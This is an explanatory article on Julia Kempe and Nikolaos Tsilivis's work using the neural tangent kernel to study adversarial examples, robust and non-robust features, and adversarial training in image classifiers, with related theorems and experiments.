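# Julia Kempe's research on adversarial robustness with the neural tangent kernel

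## Adversarial examples, predictive features and the neural tangent kernel

In 2022, Julia Kempe and Nikolaos Tsilivis of New York University asked whether the mathematics of very wide neural networks could explain why accurate image classifiers fail on images that were deliberately altered in almost imperceptible ways. Kempe is a professor of computer science, mathematics and data science, and directed the university's Center for Data Science from 2018 to 2023. Tsilivis completed his doctorate under her and now works at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

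Kempe co-wrote two papers on the question that year. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022), presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kempe, Tsilivis and Jingtong Su tried to build training images that make an ordinarily trained network resist such alterations. Tsilivis and Kempe studied the failures themselves in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), published in the main track of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Both papers use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a measure of similarity between inputs that describes how a very wide network learns.

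### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that a classifier gets wrong, where x is an image it gets right and δ is a small perturbation chosen to cause the error. Tsilivis and Kempe measure the size of δ by the largest change to any single pixel, written ‖δ‖∞, which the attacker must keep within a perturbation budget ε. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack and budget.

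To find δ, an attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss L, the quantity that training tries to make small. No one can solve this problem exactly for a typical network, so most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step and moves every pixel by the full budget:

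x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method and explained why such a crude step works. A linear model multiplies n pixel values by n weights of average size m and adds up the results. Shifting each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the change per pixel stays fixed. They argued that networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

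Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵏ), y)) )

Here Π stands for a projection that pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to within ε of its original value.

The main defence, adversarial training, uses these attacks during learning. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images and cut the 89.4% error rate to 17.9% in a network of the same kind. The general form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the task as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

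minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, PGD attacks the current network, the training algorithm updates the weights on the attacked images, and the two steps repeat. PGD might miss the worst perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The resulting losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their networks kept more than 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

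That conjecture is little help when the gradients carry no information. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, described one way this happens. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the right class approaches 1, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples may be close by. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large constant causes this without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein divided the outputs of a published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant, which restored the gradients and let PGD measure its robustness far more accurately. Researchers call this kind of failure obfuscated gradients.

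Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the classifier. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%.

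Adversarial training has held up under such tests, but it lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. On average, the clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 models at that budget is 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

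### Features that predict the label but do not survive an attack

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, including networks with a different architecture or different training images. A random defect in one network would not explain this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the cause lies in the data, because image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so networks learn these patterns alongside the shapes that people use, and separate networks learn similar ones.

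In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels look wrong. For example, they took an image of a dog, chose a target class such as cat, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". To a person, the image still shows a dog. They did this across the training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

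| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have carried information that also holds for real cats and dogs. The random-target result may have a less interesting explanation, since a perturbation towards "cat" may add a faint trace of the visible features of cats. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. The fixed-target result is harder to explain this way. Images of dogs always carry the same wrong label in that version, so a network that relied on the visible dog would misclassify the dogs in the test set,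 but the trained network still scored 43.7%.

The experiment shows that fragile, predictive patterns exist and that networks can learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out other causes of adversarial examples, and Preetum Nakkiran has constructed some that do not exploit such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also built a counterpart, the Robust Features Dataset, meant to contain only robust patterns. Tsilivis and colleagues later retested it.

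Tsilivis and Kempe took over this vocabulary and adjusted its definitions. A feature is any function φ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the sign of φ(x) serves as a guess at the label y, and the feature has two scores:

usefulness: ρ = E[ 1{sign φ(x) = y} ]

robustness: γ = E[ min over allowed δ of 1{sign φ(x + δ) = y} ]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. ρ is the feature's accuracy on unperturbed images when it is used alone as a classifier, and γ is its accuracy when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image. A feature is useful if ρ is higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. A useful feature is non-robust if γ is zero or very close to it.

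Ilyas and colleagues had scored features by their correlation with the label, the average of y · φ(x), and required a robust feature to keep a positive correlation under attack. For example, a feature that outputs only +1 or −1 might be right on 80% of clean images and 30% of attacked ones. Its correlation would fall from 0.6 to −0.4, making it non-robust by the 2019 definition. Tsilivis and Kempe would call it robust, because they require only that its accuracy under attack stay above zero. "Robust" in their results can therefore describe a feature that does worse than chance under attack. However, accuracy applies directly to problems with more than two classes.

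Neither set of definitions gives a way to find the features inside a trained network. Most researchers had looked for them in the activations of its last hidden layer. According to Tsilivis and Kempe, earlier work outside simple linear models had either shown non-robust features indirectly or assumed that they exist. The kernel offered a way to write the features as explicit functions.

### The neural tangent kernel

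Let f(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w. The NTK of two inputs x and z is the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights:

Θ(x, z) = ∇w f(x; w)ᵀ ∇w f(z; w)

A small training step on image z moves the weights along ∇w f(z; w), which changes the output at x by an amount proportional to Θ(x, z). The kernel therefore measures how strongly training on one image changes the prediction for another. Because it depends on the current weights, it can change throughout training in a finite network, where researchers call it the empirical NTK.

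Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that both the randomness and the change disappear as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. The kernel then depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of its initial weights. A network with one hidden layer of n units and a single number as input, an example that also appears in a survey titled *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), is enough to see why. Write its output as

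f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢx)

where σ is the activation function and the weights aᵢ and wᵢ start as independent random draws. Differentiating with respect to every weight gives

Θ(x, z) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ σ(wᵢx) σ(wᵢz) + aᵢ² σ′(wᵢx) σ′(wᵢz) xz ]

This is an average over n units, so by the law of large numbers it settles on a fixed value as n grows, whatever the random draw. During training, the gradient for each weight contains the factor 1/√n, so each weight moves by an amount of that order and the terms of the average hardly change. The output still changes, because the n movements each contribute about 1/n and their total does not shrink as n grows.

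*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that, with squared loss and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the change in the kernel over the whole of training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the network's width n grows. The gap between the network and a model that is linear in its weights shrinks at least as fast. That model is generally still nonlinear in its input, so how it responds to a perturbed image is still worth studying.

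Training with a nearly constant kernel is called the lazy regime. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues objected that it may be too simple to describe realistic networks. Lee and colleagues responded with experiments. In one, the behaviour of a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10, closely matched that of its linear counterpart. They also found that the mismatch grows with the size of the training set unless the network is also made wider. Tsilivis and Kempe accept that networks of ordinary proportions trained with large learning rates leave the lazy regime, so results from the constant kernel do not automatically apply to them.

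### The prediction as a formula

Once the kernel is constant, no one needs to run the training to know its outcome. Let X be the training images, Y their labels, η the learning rate and t the training time. For squared loss, the prediction for any input x is

fₜ(x) = Θ(x, X)ᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ ( I − exp(−ηt Θ(X, X)) ) Y

Θ(x, X) lists the similarities between x and each training image, and Θ(X, X) is the matrix of similarities among the training images. The factor in brackets is zero at the start of training and approaches the identity matrix I as t grows. The formula then reduces to kernel regression, a weighted sum of similarities to the training images. The formula gives the average output over random initialisations, so Tsilivis and Kempe often subtract a real network's initial output before comparing the network with the formula.

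The formula also fixes the order of learning. On the training images themselves the first two factors cancel, leaving

fₜ(X) = ( I − exp(−ηt Θ(X, X)) ) Y

Now split the kernel matrix into its eigenvectors vᵢ, each a pattern of values across the training images, with eigenvalues λᵢ. The part of the labels that lies along vᵢ obeys

vᵢᵀ fₜ(X) = ( 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) ) vᵢᵀ Y

The remaining error along vᵢ decays as exp(−ηλᵢt), so the network fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. With their learning rate of 1, the error along the first pattern halves in about 15 units of time and along the second in about 640. The first pattern is nearly a constant function, which explains much of the gap. Patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, and Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to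 stop training early. Tsilivis and Kempe later tested whether the patterns a network fits first are also the robust ones.

For work on robustness, the great convenience of the formula is that one can differentiate it. The test image x enters only through the similarities Θ(x, X), so the gradient is

∇ₓ fₜ(x) = ∇ₓ Θ(x, X)ᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ ( I − exp(−ηt Θ(X, X)) ) Y

An FGSM attack requires this, and it can be computed from the architecture and the training data without trained weights. The formula also contains the training images and labels, so gradient descent can adjust the images directly. In an ordinary network, the images and labels influence the prediction through thousands of weight updates. Tsilivis and colleagues used this direct dependence in an algorithm they named adv-KIP, which recasts the min-max problem to minimise over the training set instead of the weights. Evaluating the kernel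 takes a lot of computation, which confined their experiments to the kernels of relatively shallow networks.

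## What closed-form kernels show about attacks and features

### An attack computed before training

With two classes, the NTK formula turns an image into a single number, whose sign is the predicted class. To attack this prediction, Tsilivis and Kempe pass the number through the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which converts it into a probability for class +1, and measure the error with cross-entropy. For an image x with label y, the gradient of the loss is

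∇ₓL = ( σ(fₜ(x)) − ŷ ) ∇ₓfₜ(x)

where ŷ is 1 for label +1 and 0 for label −1. The sigmoid always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the factor in brackets is negative when y = +1 and positive when y = −1. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so the size of this factor doesn't matter, and the attack becomes

x̃ = x − yε · sign(∇ₓfₜ(x))

This pushes the prediction away from the correct class. With more than two classes, the calculation is the same except that a softmax, which assigns a probability to each class, replaces the sigmoid.

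The closed formula for ∇ₓfₜ(x) contains the learning rate and the training time, but both drop out for a network trained to convergence. An attacker who knows the architecture and has the labelled training data can therefore compute the attack before anyone trains the network. White-box attacks such as FGSM and PGD use the network's weights, while black-box attacks send it queries or train a substitute network. The kernel attack needs none of these, although the training data may be as hard to obtain as the weights.

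Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on two-layer networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. The kernel of such a network has a short formula:

Θ(x, z) = ( 1/2 − θ/2π ) xᵀz

where θ is the angle between x and z. They trained networks of width 1,000 and 10,000, with three random seeds, on the ten MNIST digits and on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. To stay near the lazy regime, they froze the second layer and used a small learning rate for 100,000 passes through the data. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

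The loss gradients of the networks and the kernel pointed in nearly the same direction throughout training. Adversarial images computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks using the networks' own gradients, and both eventually drove robust accuracy to 0%. The random seed made almost no difference. The close match between the gradients is stronger evidence for the theory than the drop in accuracy, because adversarial examples often fool networks they weren't computed from. The match may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks with the same architecture, since the gradients of differently initialised networks all cluster around the kernel's.

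The test only partly models a real attack. Tsilivis and Kempe chose training conditions that suit the theory. To compare gradients during training, they also matched the kernel's time scale by hand to the networks' 1,000th pass through the data. An attacker without access to the network could not do this matching, but could use the formula for a fully trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe call for a broader study across architectures and datasets before concluding that kernel attacks are generally as strong as white-box ones.

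### Splitting the prediction into features

The same formula gives an explicit definition of a feature. At the end of training, the prediction is

f(x) = Θ(x, X)ᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

The inverse of the kernel matrix has the same eigenvectors vᵢ as the matrix itself, with eigenvalues 1/λᵢ. Writing the inverse as a sum over eigenvectors splits the prediction into one term for each:

f(x) = Σᵢ f⁽ⁱ⁾(x), with f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λᵢ) · Θ(x, X)ᵀvᵢ · vᵢᵀY

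Each term f⁽ⁱ⁾ is a kernel feature. The product vᵢᵀY measures how closely the training labels follow the pattern vᵢ, and Θ(x, X)ᵀvᵢ measures how strongly the new image x matches it. Stopping training at time t multiplies each feature by 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt). The gradient of the prediction also splits into one term per feature, which shows how much each feature contributes to an attack.

An example with two training points shows how this works. Take the linear kernel Θ(x, z) = xᵀz and the points (1, 0), labelled +1, and (0, 0.1), labelled −1. The kernel matrix is diagonal with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the two features are

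f⁽¹⁾(x) = x₁ and f⁽²⁾(x) = (1/0.01) · 0.1x₂ · (−1) = −10x₂

The full prediction is f(x) = x₁ − 10x₂, which equals 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, so it fits both labels exactly. Its gradient is (1, −10). With a budget of 0.1, the attack moves the first point to (0.9, 0.1), where f = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the predicted class changes. The second feature accounts for 1.0 of the drop of 1.1 because its small eigenvalue gives x₂ a large weight.

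If training stops at t = 5 with a learning rate of 1, the first feature has reached 99.3% of its final size and the second only 4.9%, so the prediction is about 0.993x₁ − 0.488x₂. The attacked point (0.9, 0.1) still scores about 0.85, so the classifier gets it right. Early stopping does not protect the second training point. Its score is only about −0.05, and an attack that moves it to (0.1, 0) makes the score positive. Dropping the second feature altogether is worse for this point. That feature is fragile, but it is the only one that carries information about the point, so the remaining prediction, x₁, gives the point a score of 0 and therefore no class.

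### Which features are robust

Tsilivis and Kempe estimated the usefulness of each kernel feature on held-out images. They estimated its robustness by attacking the same images with FGSM, using that feature's gradient. They did this for seven kernels, five from fully connected networks of different depths and two from convolutional networks. They computed each kernel from 10,000 training images per dataset.

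Among the first 100 features plotted, those with the largest eigenvalues tend to be robust. Many others are useful but lose almost all their accuracy under attack. Because training fits patterns with large eigenvalues first, a wide network should learn mostly robust features early and add fragile ones later. This would explain why standard training gains clean accuracy while losing robustness.

The leading features also look alike across the seven kernels. Tsilivis and Kempe visualised each feature using its gradient at a given image. For a photograph of a car, the fourth feature seems to capture the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. The useful but fragile features look like random noise to a person. This makes concrete the distinction Ilyas and colleagues drew between robust and non-robust features, at least for these kernels.

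A feature's measured robustness is only an upper limit on its true robustness, because a single FGSM step may miss a perturbation that a stronger attack would find. The plots also cover only the first 100 of each kernel's thousands of features, and the architectures are simple.

If the leading features are robust, discarding the others might produce a robust classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this without retraining. They ranked the features by measured robustness, kept the r most robust with their original eigenvalues, and increased r step by step. At each step, they measured clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and ten-step PGD, using attacks computed from both the reduced kernel and the full one.

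On cars versus planes, the reduced kernels gained some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate number of features. On the ten MNIST digits, no selection of features gave good accuracy without losing robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe concluded that the robust features of a standard model are probably not enough for robust classification, and that some change to the training data, such as adversarial training, seems necessary. The evidence covers only the kernels they tried and one way of choosing features. A method that learned new robust features or reweighted the existing ones could do better.

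### Why lazy networks can be vulnerable

A 2022 theorem by Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, also concerns attacks that take a single gradient step. It covers two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units and d-dimensional inputs of length 1. The first-layer weights start as standard normal draws, and the second-layer weights are fixed at random to +1 or −1. The theorem allows any training algorithm that leaves each hidden unit's weight vector within C/√m of its starting point, for some constant C. The width m must be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24).

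Under these conditions, for any given input, a gradient step of length about 1/√d reverses the prediction with high probability. So for any data distribution on the sphere, such a network has a robust error of at least 90% at a budget of about this size. The proof shows that the size of the output stays roughly constant as d grows, while its gradient with respect to the input has length at least √d/4. The gradient hardly changes over so short a step, so moving a distance of order 1/√d along it changes the output by a constant amount, enough to change its sign.

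This result supports the observation that one-step attacks fool lazy networks, but the large gradient in its proof comes from the random initial weights, which lazy training changes too little to remove that gradient. Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the initial output of their networks, so their attack targets what the networks learned from the data. The theorem therefore doesn't show that useful but fragile features cause the vulnerability. It also requires much wider networks than those used in practice. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, d^2.4 is about 8.8 million hidden units, while the networks of Tsilivis and Kempe had at most 10,000.

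The predicted scaling nevertheless appeared in much narrower networks. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, using images of 25 to 784 pixels. The smallest perturbation that changed a prediction, relative to the length of the image, shrank roughly as 1/√d. They also trained networks adversarially while keeping the weights close to their starting values. With 1,000 hidden units, robust accuracy fell to 0 once the perturbation was slightly longer than 5/√d. When they let the weights move somewhat further than 25/√m, adversarial training produced networks that resisted PGD completely at a perturbation length of 0.2.

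A different initialisation can avoid the problem. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, measured the sensitivity of a model f at a test input z as

S(z) = ‖z‖₂ · ‖∇f(z)‖₂

which is, up to first order, the largest change in the output for a given relative change in the input. They call a model robust if S stays bounded as the data and the model grow. Their theorems assume centred inputs of length √d, drawn from a distribution under which smooth functions stay close to their average.

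Their negative result is about random features models, in which the hidden layer keeps its random initial weights and only the output layer is trained. With N training examples, the sensitivity grows at least as fast as N^(1/6), regardless of the number of hidden units. The theorem requires noisy labels and a smooth, nonlinear activation whose slope does not average to zero over normally distributed inputs. The number of hidden units must grow faster than both N and d, and N must grow more slowly than d^1.5, in each case by a margin of some logarithmic factors.

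Bombari and colleagues proved the opposite for the NTK model of a two-layer network with 2k hidden units. If N is at most of order k, the sensitivity is at most of order log k · √(N/k), so it stays bounded when k grows sufficiently faster than N. The two halves of the network start with equal weights and opposite signs, so the initial output is zero for every input. Bombari and colleagues note that earlier work found this initialization necessary for robustness after lazy training. The activation must also be even, giving the same value for u and −u, as u² does.

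This positive result is consistent with the 0% robust accuracy that Tsilivis and Kempe measured, because ReLU is not even. The theorem also requires k to be at most of order d, so it applies only when there are far fewer training images than pixels. The theorem limits how fast the output changes but does not guarantee that the prediction is right. The result bears most directly on the finding that features look alike across architectures. Tsilivis and Kempe compared kernels that differed in depth and in the use of convolution, but the activation function may matter more. Bombari and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 1,600 training examples. Models with the even activation u² had clearly lower sensitivity than models with tanh, an S-shaped activation that is not even.

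### Early stopping and noisy labels

If a network learns robust features first, stopping early should make it more robust. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for regression, where the labels are numbers that equal a true function f* plus random noise. They define the adversarial risk of an estimate f as

R(f) = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ r of ( f(x′) − f*(x) )² ]

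Their theorem assumes a fixed number of dimensions d and inputs spread over the unit cube with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere. The noise is independent, with mean zero and no heavy tails, and f* has a degree of smoothness s greater than d/2. The network is fully connected, uses ReLU, has at least two hidden layers and starts with an output of zero. With n training examples and a suitable stopping time, which depends on n, s and d, the NTK prediction has a risk of at most order

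n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + r^(2·min(1, s))

No method can achieve a better order over this class of functions. The first term is the usual error from limited data. The second arises because f* itself changes within the attacker's reach. A real network that is wide enough achieves the same rate.

Training to convergence removes this guarantee. If the noise is Gaussian, f* is bounded and n·rᵈ grows without limit, the solution that fits every label exactly has an adversarial risk of at least a constant times log(n·rᵈ). The same bound already holds once training time exceeds n^(6/d + 1). An attacker can move a test input to a nearby training point whose label is very noisy. On the order of n·rᵈ training points are within reach, and the largest squared error among them grows with the logarithm of that number.

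This weakness extends beyond the NTK. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a similar lower bound for every method that fits noisy labels exactly or almost exactly, under a slightly different smoothness assumption. More training data can make such a method less robust, because it puts more noisy points within the attacker's reach. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

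These theorems agree with the order of learning that Tsilivis and Kempe observed, but differ on why late training does harm. In the theorems, the network fits noise late in training, whereas the late features that Tsilivis and Kempe found predict the labels of held-out images, so they cannot be noise alone. The attack in the proofs also depends on many training points being nearby. In CIFAR-10, the region within 8/255 of an image in each of its 3,072 dimensions fills at most (16/255)^3072 of the space of possible images, so evenly spread training images would practically never fall inside it.

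Hou and colleagues did find the predicted pattern in regression experiments. Adversarial risk first fell during training and then rose again on one- and five-dimensional synthetic data and on a medical dataset with ten variables. On the five-dimensional and medical data, it levelled off at a high value instead of continuing to grow.

Evidence from images is more mixed. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, which compare images by their distance and are not derived from a network. They found that a ridge penalty, which penalises large solutions and has an effect similar to early stopping in kernel regression, made little difference to robustness unless it was very large. A very large penalty improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy. Kernel regression fits its training data exactly or almost exactly,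 yet it generally lost accuracy more slowly under attack than standard networks did on small greyscale images of clothing, Japanese characters and digits. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over fully connected networks was at most 4 percentage points on four of five pairs of classes, and a small convolutional network was more robust than the kernels to attacks that limit how much each pixel can change.

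The loss function made a large difference to robustness. On the Japanese characters at a budget of 40/255, a Gaussian kernel trained with logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, although almost all the other models had higher clean accuracy. With squared loss, which the closed-form NTK prediction also uses, the Gaussian kernel kept only 12.5%, little better than chance for ten classes.

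## How the kernel changes when an ordinary network is trained adversarially

To see what adversarial training does inside a network, Tsilivis and Kempe left the lazy regime and measured the empirical NTK of ordinary convolutional networks during training. With a small learning rate η, the network's output on the current batch of images Xₜ changes at the rate

∂f/∂t = −η Θₜ(Xₜ, Xₜ) ∂L/∂f

In the lazy regime, the kernel Θ and the training images X both stay fixed. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights change, and adversarial training also changes the images at every step, so no single kernel matrix describes all of training. But the kernel at each moment still determines how the output responds to the next small step, so it is worth measuring how the kernel changes.

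### Measuring a moving kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe compared kernels from different points in training with a distance that ignores scale:

d(Θᵢ, Θⱼ) = 1 − Tr(ΘᵢΘⱼᵀ) / ( √Tr(ΘᵢΘᵢᵀ) · √Tr(ΘⱼΘⱼᵀ) )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is written out as one long vector. Doubling every entry of a kernel leaves the distance at zero, so d measures only rotation, meaning a change in which images the network treats as relatively similar. They measured the kernel's size separately, with the Frobenius norm:

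‖Θ‖ = √( Σᵢ λᵢ² )

Their third measure is the share of the squared eigenvalues that belongs to the 20 largest:

C₂₀ = ( λ₁² + … + λ₂₀² ) / ( λ₁² + … + λₙ² )

Squaring gives the largest values more weight. For example, if a matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the 3 makes up 75% of the sum but 90% of the sum of squares.

The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional layers, with 32 channels in the first two, 64 in the next two and 128 in the last two. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Tsilivis and Kempe trained both for 200 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.01, without data augmentation or weight decay. They wanted to analyse the kernel rather than reach the best possible accuracy. For adversarial training they used 20-step PGD with the same budgets as in their kernel attack. They computed the kernel on the same batch of images throughout.

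### Faster rotation, slower growth

Under both kinds of training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. Under adversarial training it moved further from its starting point, but the slow phase began much earlier, and after a few epochs the kernel had almost stopped rotating and growing. Under standard training it kept growing, and its norm ended up orders of magnitude larger. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust network should treat two images as similar less readily, which would keep the entries of the kernel small. But the norm alone is a poor measure of robustness, because multiplying a kernel by a constant does not change the prediction of fully trained kernel regression.

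The 20 largest eigenvalues also held a larger share under adversarial training, and the share stayed high. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the part of the kernel belonging to these eigenvalues rotated about as much as the whole kernel under adversarial training, but less than the whole kernel under standard training. Adversarial training therefore seems to change the leading features themselves as well as their weight.

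The MNIST results were similar, except when Tsilivis and Kempe trained with single-step FGSM instead of PGD. The share of the leading eigenvalues then fell below its level under standard training. They think this is likely related to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones. If so, the exception fits the general pattern, because the concentration disappears under a form of adversarial training that tends to fail.

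Because the kernel settles early, Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether the rest of adversarial training is nearly linear in the weights. They replaced the CIFAR-10 network with its linear approximation at the start of training, after 25 epochs or after 50, and continued adversarial training on the linear model, using attacks computed against that model. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with training of the full network. The earlier they made the switch, the wider the gap between clean and robust accuracy. The small changes in the kernel after the first epochs therefore still appear to matter.

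### Does the network come to rely on robust features?

Tsilivis and Kempe infer from the larger share of the leading eigenvalues that adversarial training makes the network depend more on its most robust features. This assumes that features with larger eigenvalues are more robust, which they had shown only for fixed kernels. They did not attack the individual features of the kernels that adversarial training produced. They also found only a correlation between robust networks and more concentrated kernels, since no experiment changed the concentration while holding everything else constant.

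There is a further difficulty in treating an eigenvalue as the importance of a feature. On the training images, a kernel feature of a fully trained model is

f⁽ⁱ⁾(X) = (1/λᵢ) · Θ(X, X)vᵢ · vᵢᵀY = vᵢ · vᵢᵀY

The eigenvalue cancels, so the size of the feature depends on how closely the labels follow the pattern vᵢ. On these images, the eigenvalue matters only if training stops early. So a concentrated kernel can still produce a fragile classifier if the labels also depend on patterns with small eigenvalues, as in the example with two training points.

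The choice of images used to compute the kernel may also matter. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) computed separate kernels for clean and attacked images after every epoch, which makes it possible to distinguish a change in the network from a change in its inputs.

### Training a new classifier on the learned kernel

A more direct test is to take the kernel from a trained network, discard the network's predictions and see whether a new classifier built on the kernel is robust. Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, did this in a study presented at the same 2022 conference. They trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for up to 100 epochs, with either standard or adversarial training. In a second stage of 100 epochs, they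 froze the kernel at the weights θₜ reached so far and trained the linear model

f(x) = (θ − θₜ)ᵀ ∇f(x; θₜ)

This model outputs zero for every image when the second stage begins. The first stage can influence it only through the kernel, so if the second stage uses only clean images, any robustness must come from the kernel. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255, averaged over three runs. For comparison, ordinary adversarial training reached 81.58% clean and 51.77% robust accuracy.

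| Source of the frozen kernel | Clean accuracy, second stage on clean images | Robust accuracy, second stage on clean images | Clean accuracy, second stage adversarial | Robust accuracy, second stage adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.11% | 0.00% | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| 100 epochs of standard training | 85.06% | 41.41% | 84.85% | 76.15% |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.65% | 55.46% | 81.23% | 57.50% |

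A classifier that used the kernel from adversarial training reached 55.46% robust accuracy without being trained on any adversarial examples. This result supports Tsilivis and Kempe's view that adversarial training builds robustness into the kernel, and it doesn't depend on any assumptions about eigenvalues.

The kernel from standard training gave the new classifier 41.41% robust accuracy, although results varied widely between runs, while the network it came from had essentially none. A network can therefore have a kernel that supports robust predictions without being robust itself. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network's output accumulates contributions from every kernel it passes through, and that the network fits most of the data early, before the kernel has become robust. So although models with a fixed kernel learn robust features first, networks whose kernel changes during training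 may not.

PGD may also overstate these results. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that it was designed to fool ordinary networks and has not been shown to work well against the linear models. In one of their experiments, a network had 48.73% robust accuracy after ten epochs of adversarial training, and a second stage of training with the kernel frozen raised this to 62.09%. When they instead let the kernel move during the second stage, at a very low learning rate, it rotated by a distance of only 0.014, yet robust accuracy was 44.99%. The experiment cannot show whether the robustness depends on keeping the kernel almost exactly in place or whether PGD is less effective against the frozen model. The same doubt applies to the 76.15% robust accuracy that adversarial training reached on the kernel from standard training, for which Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation.

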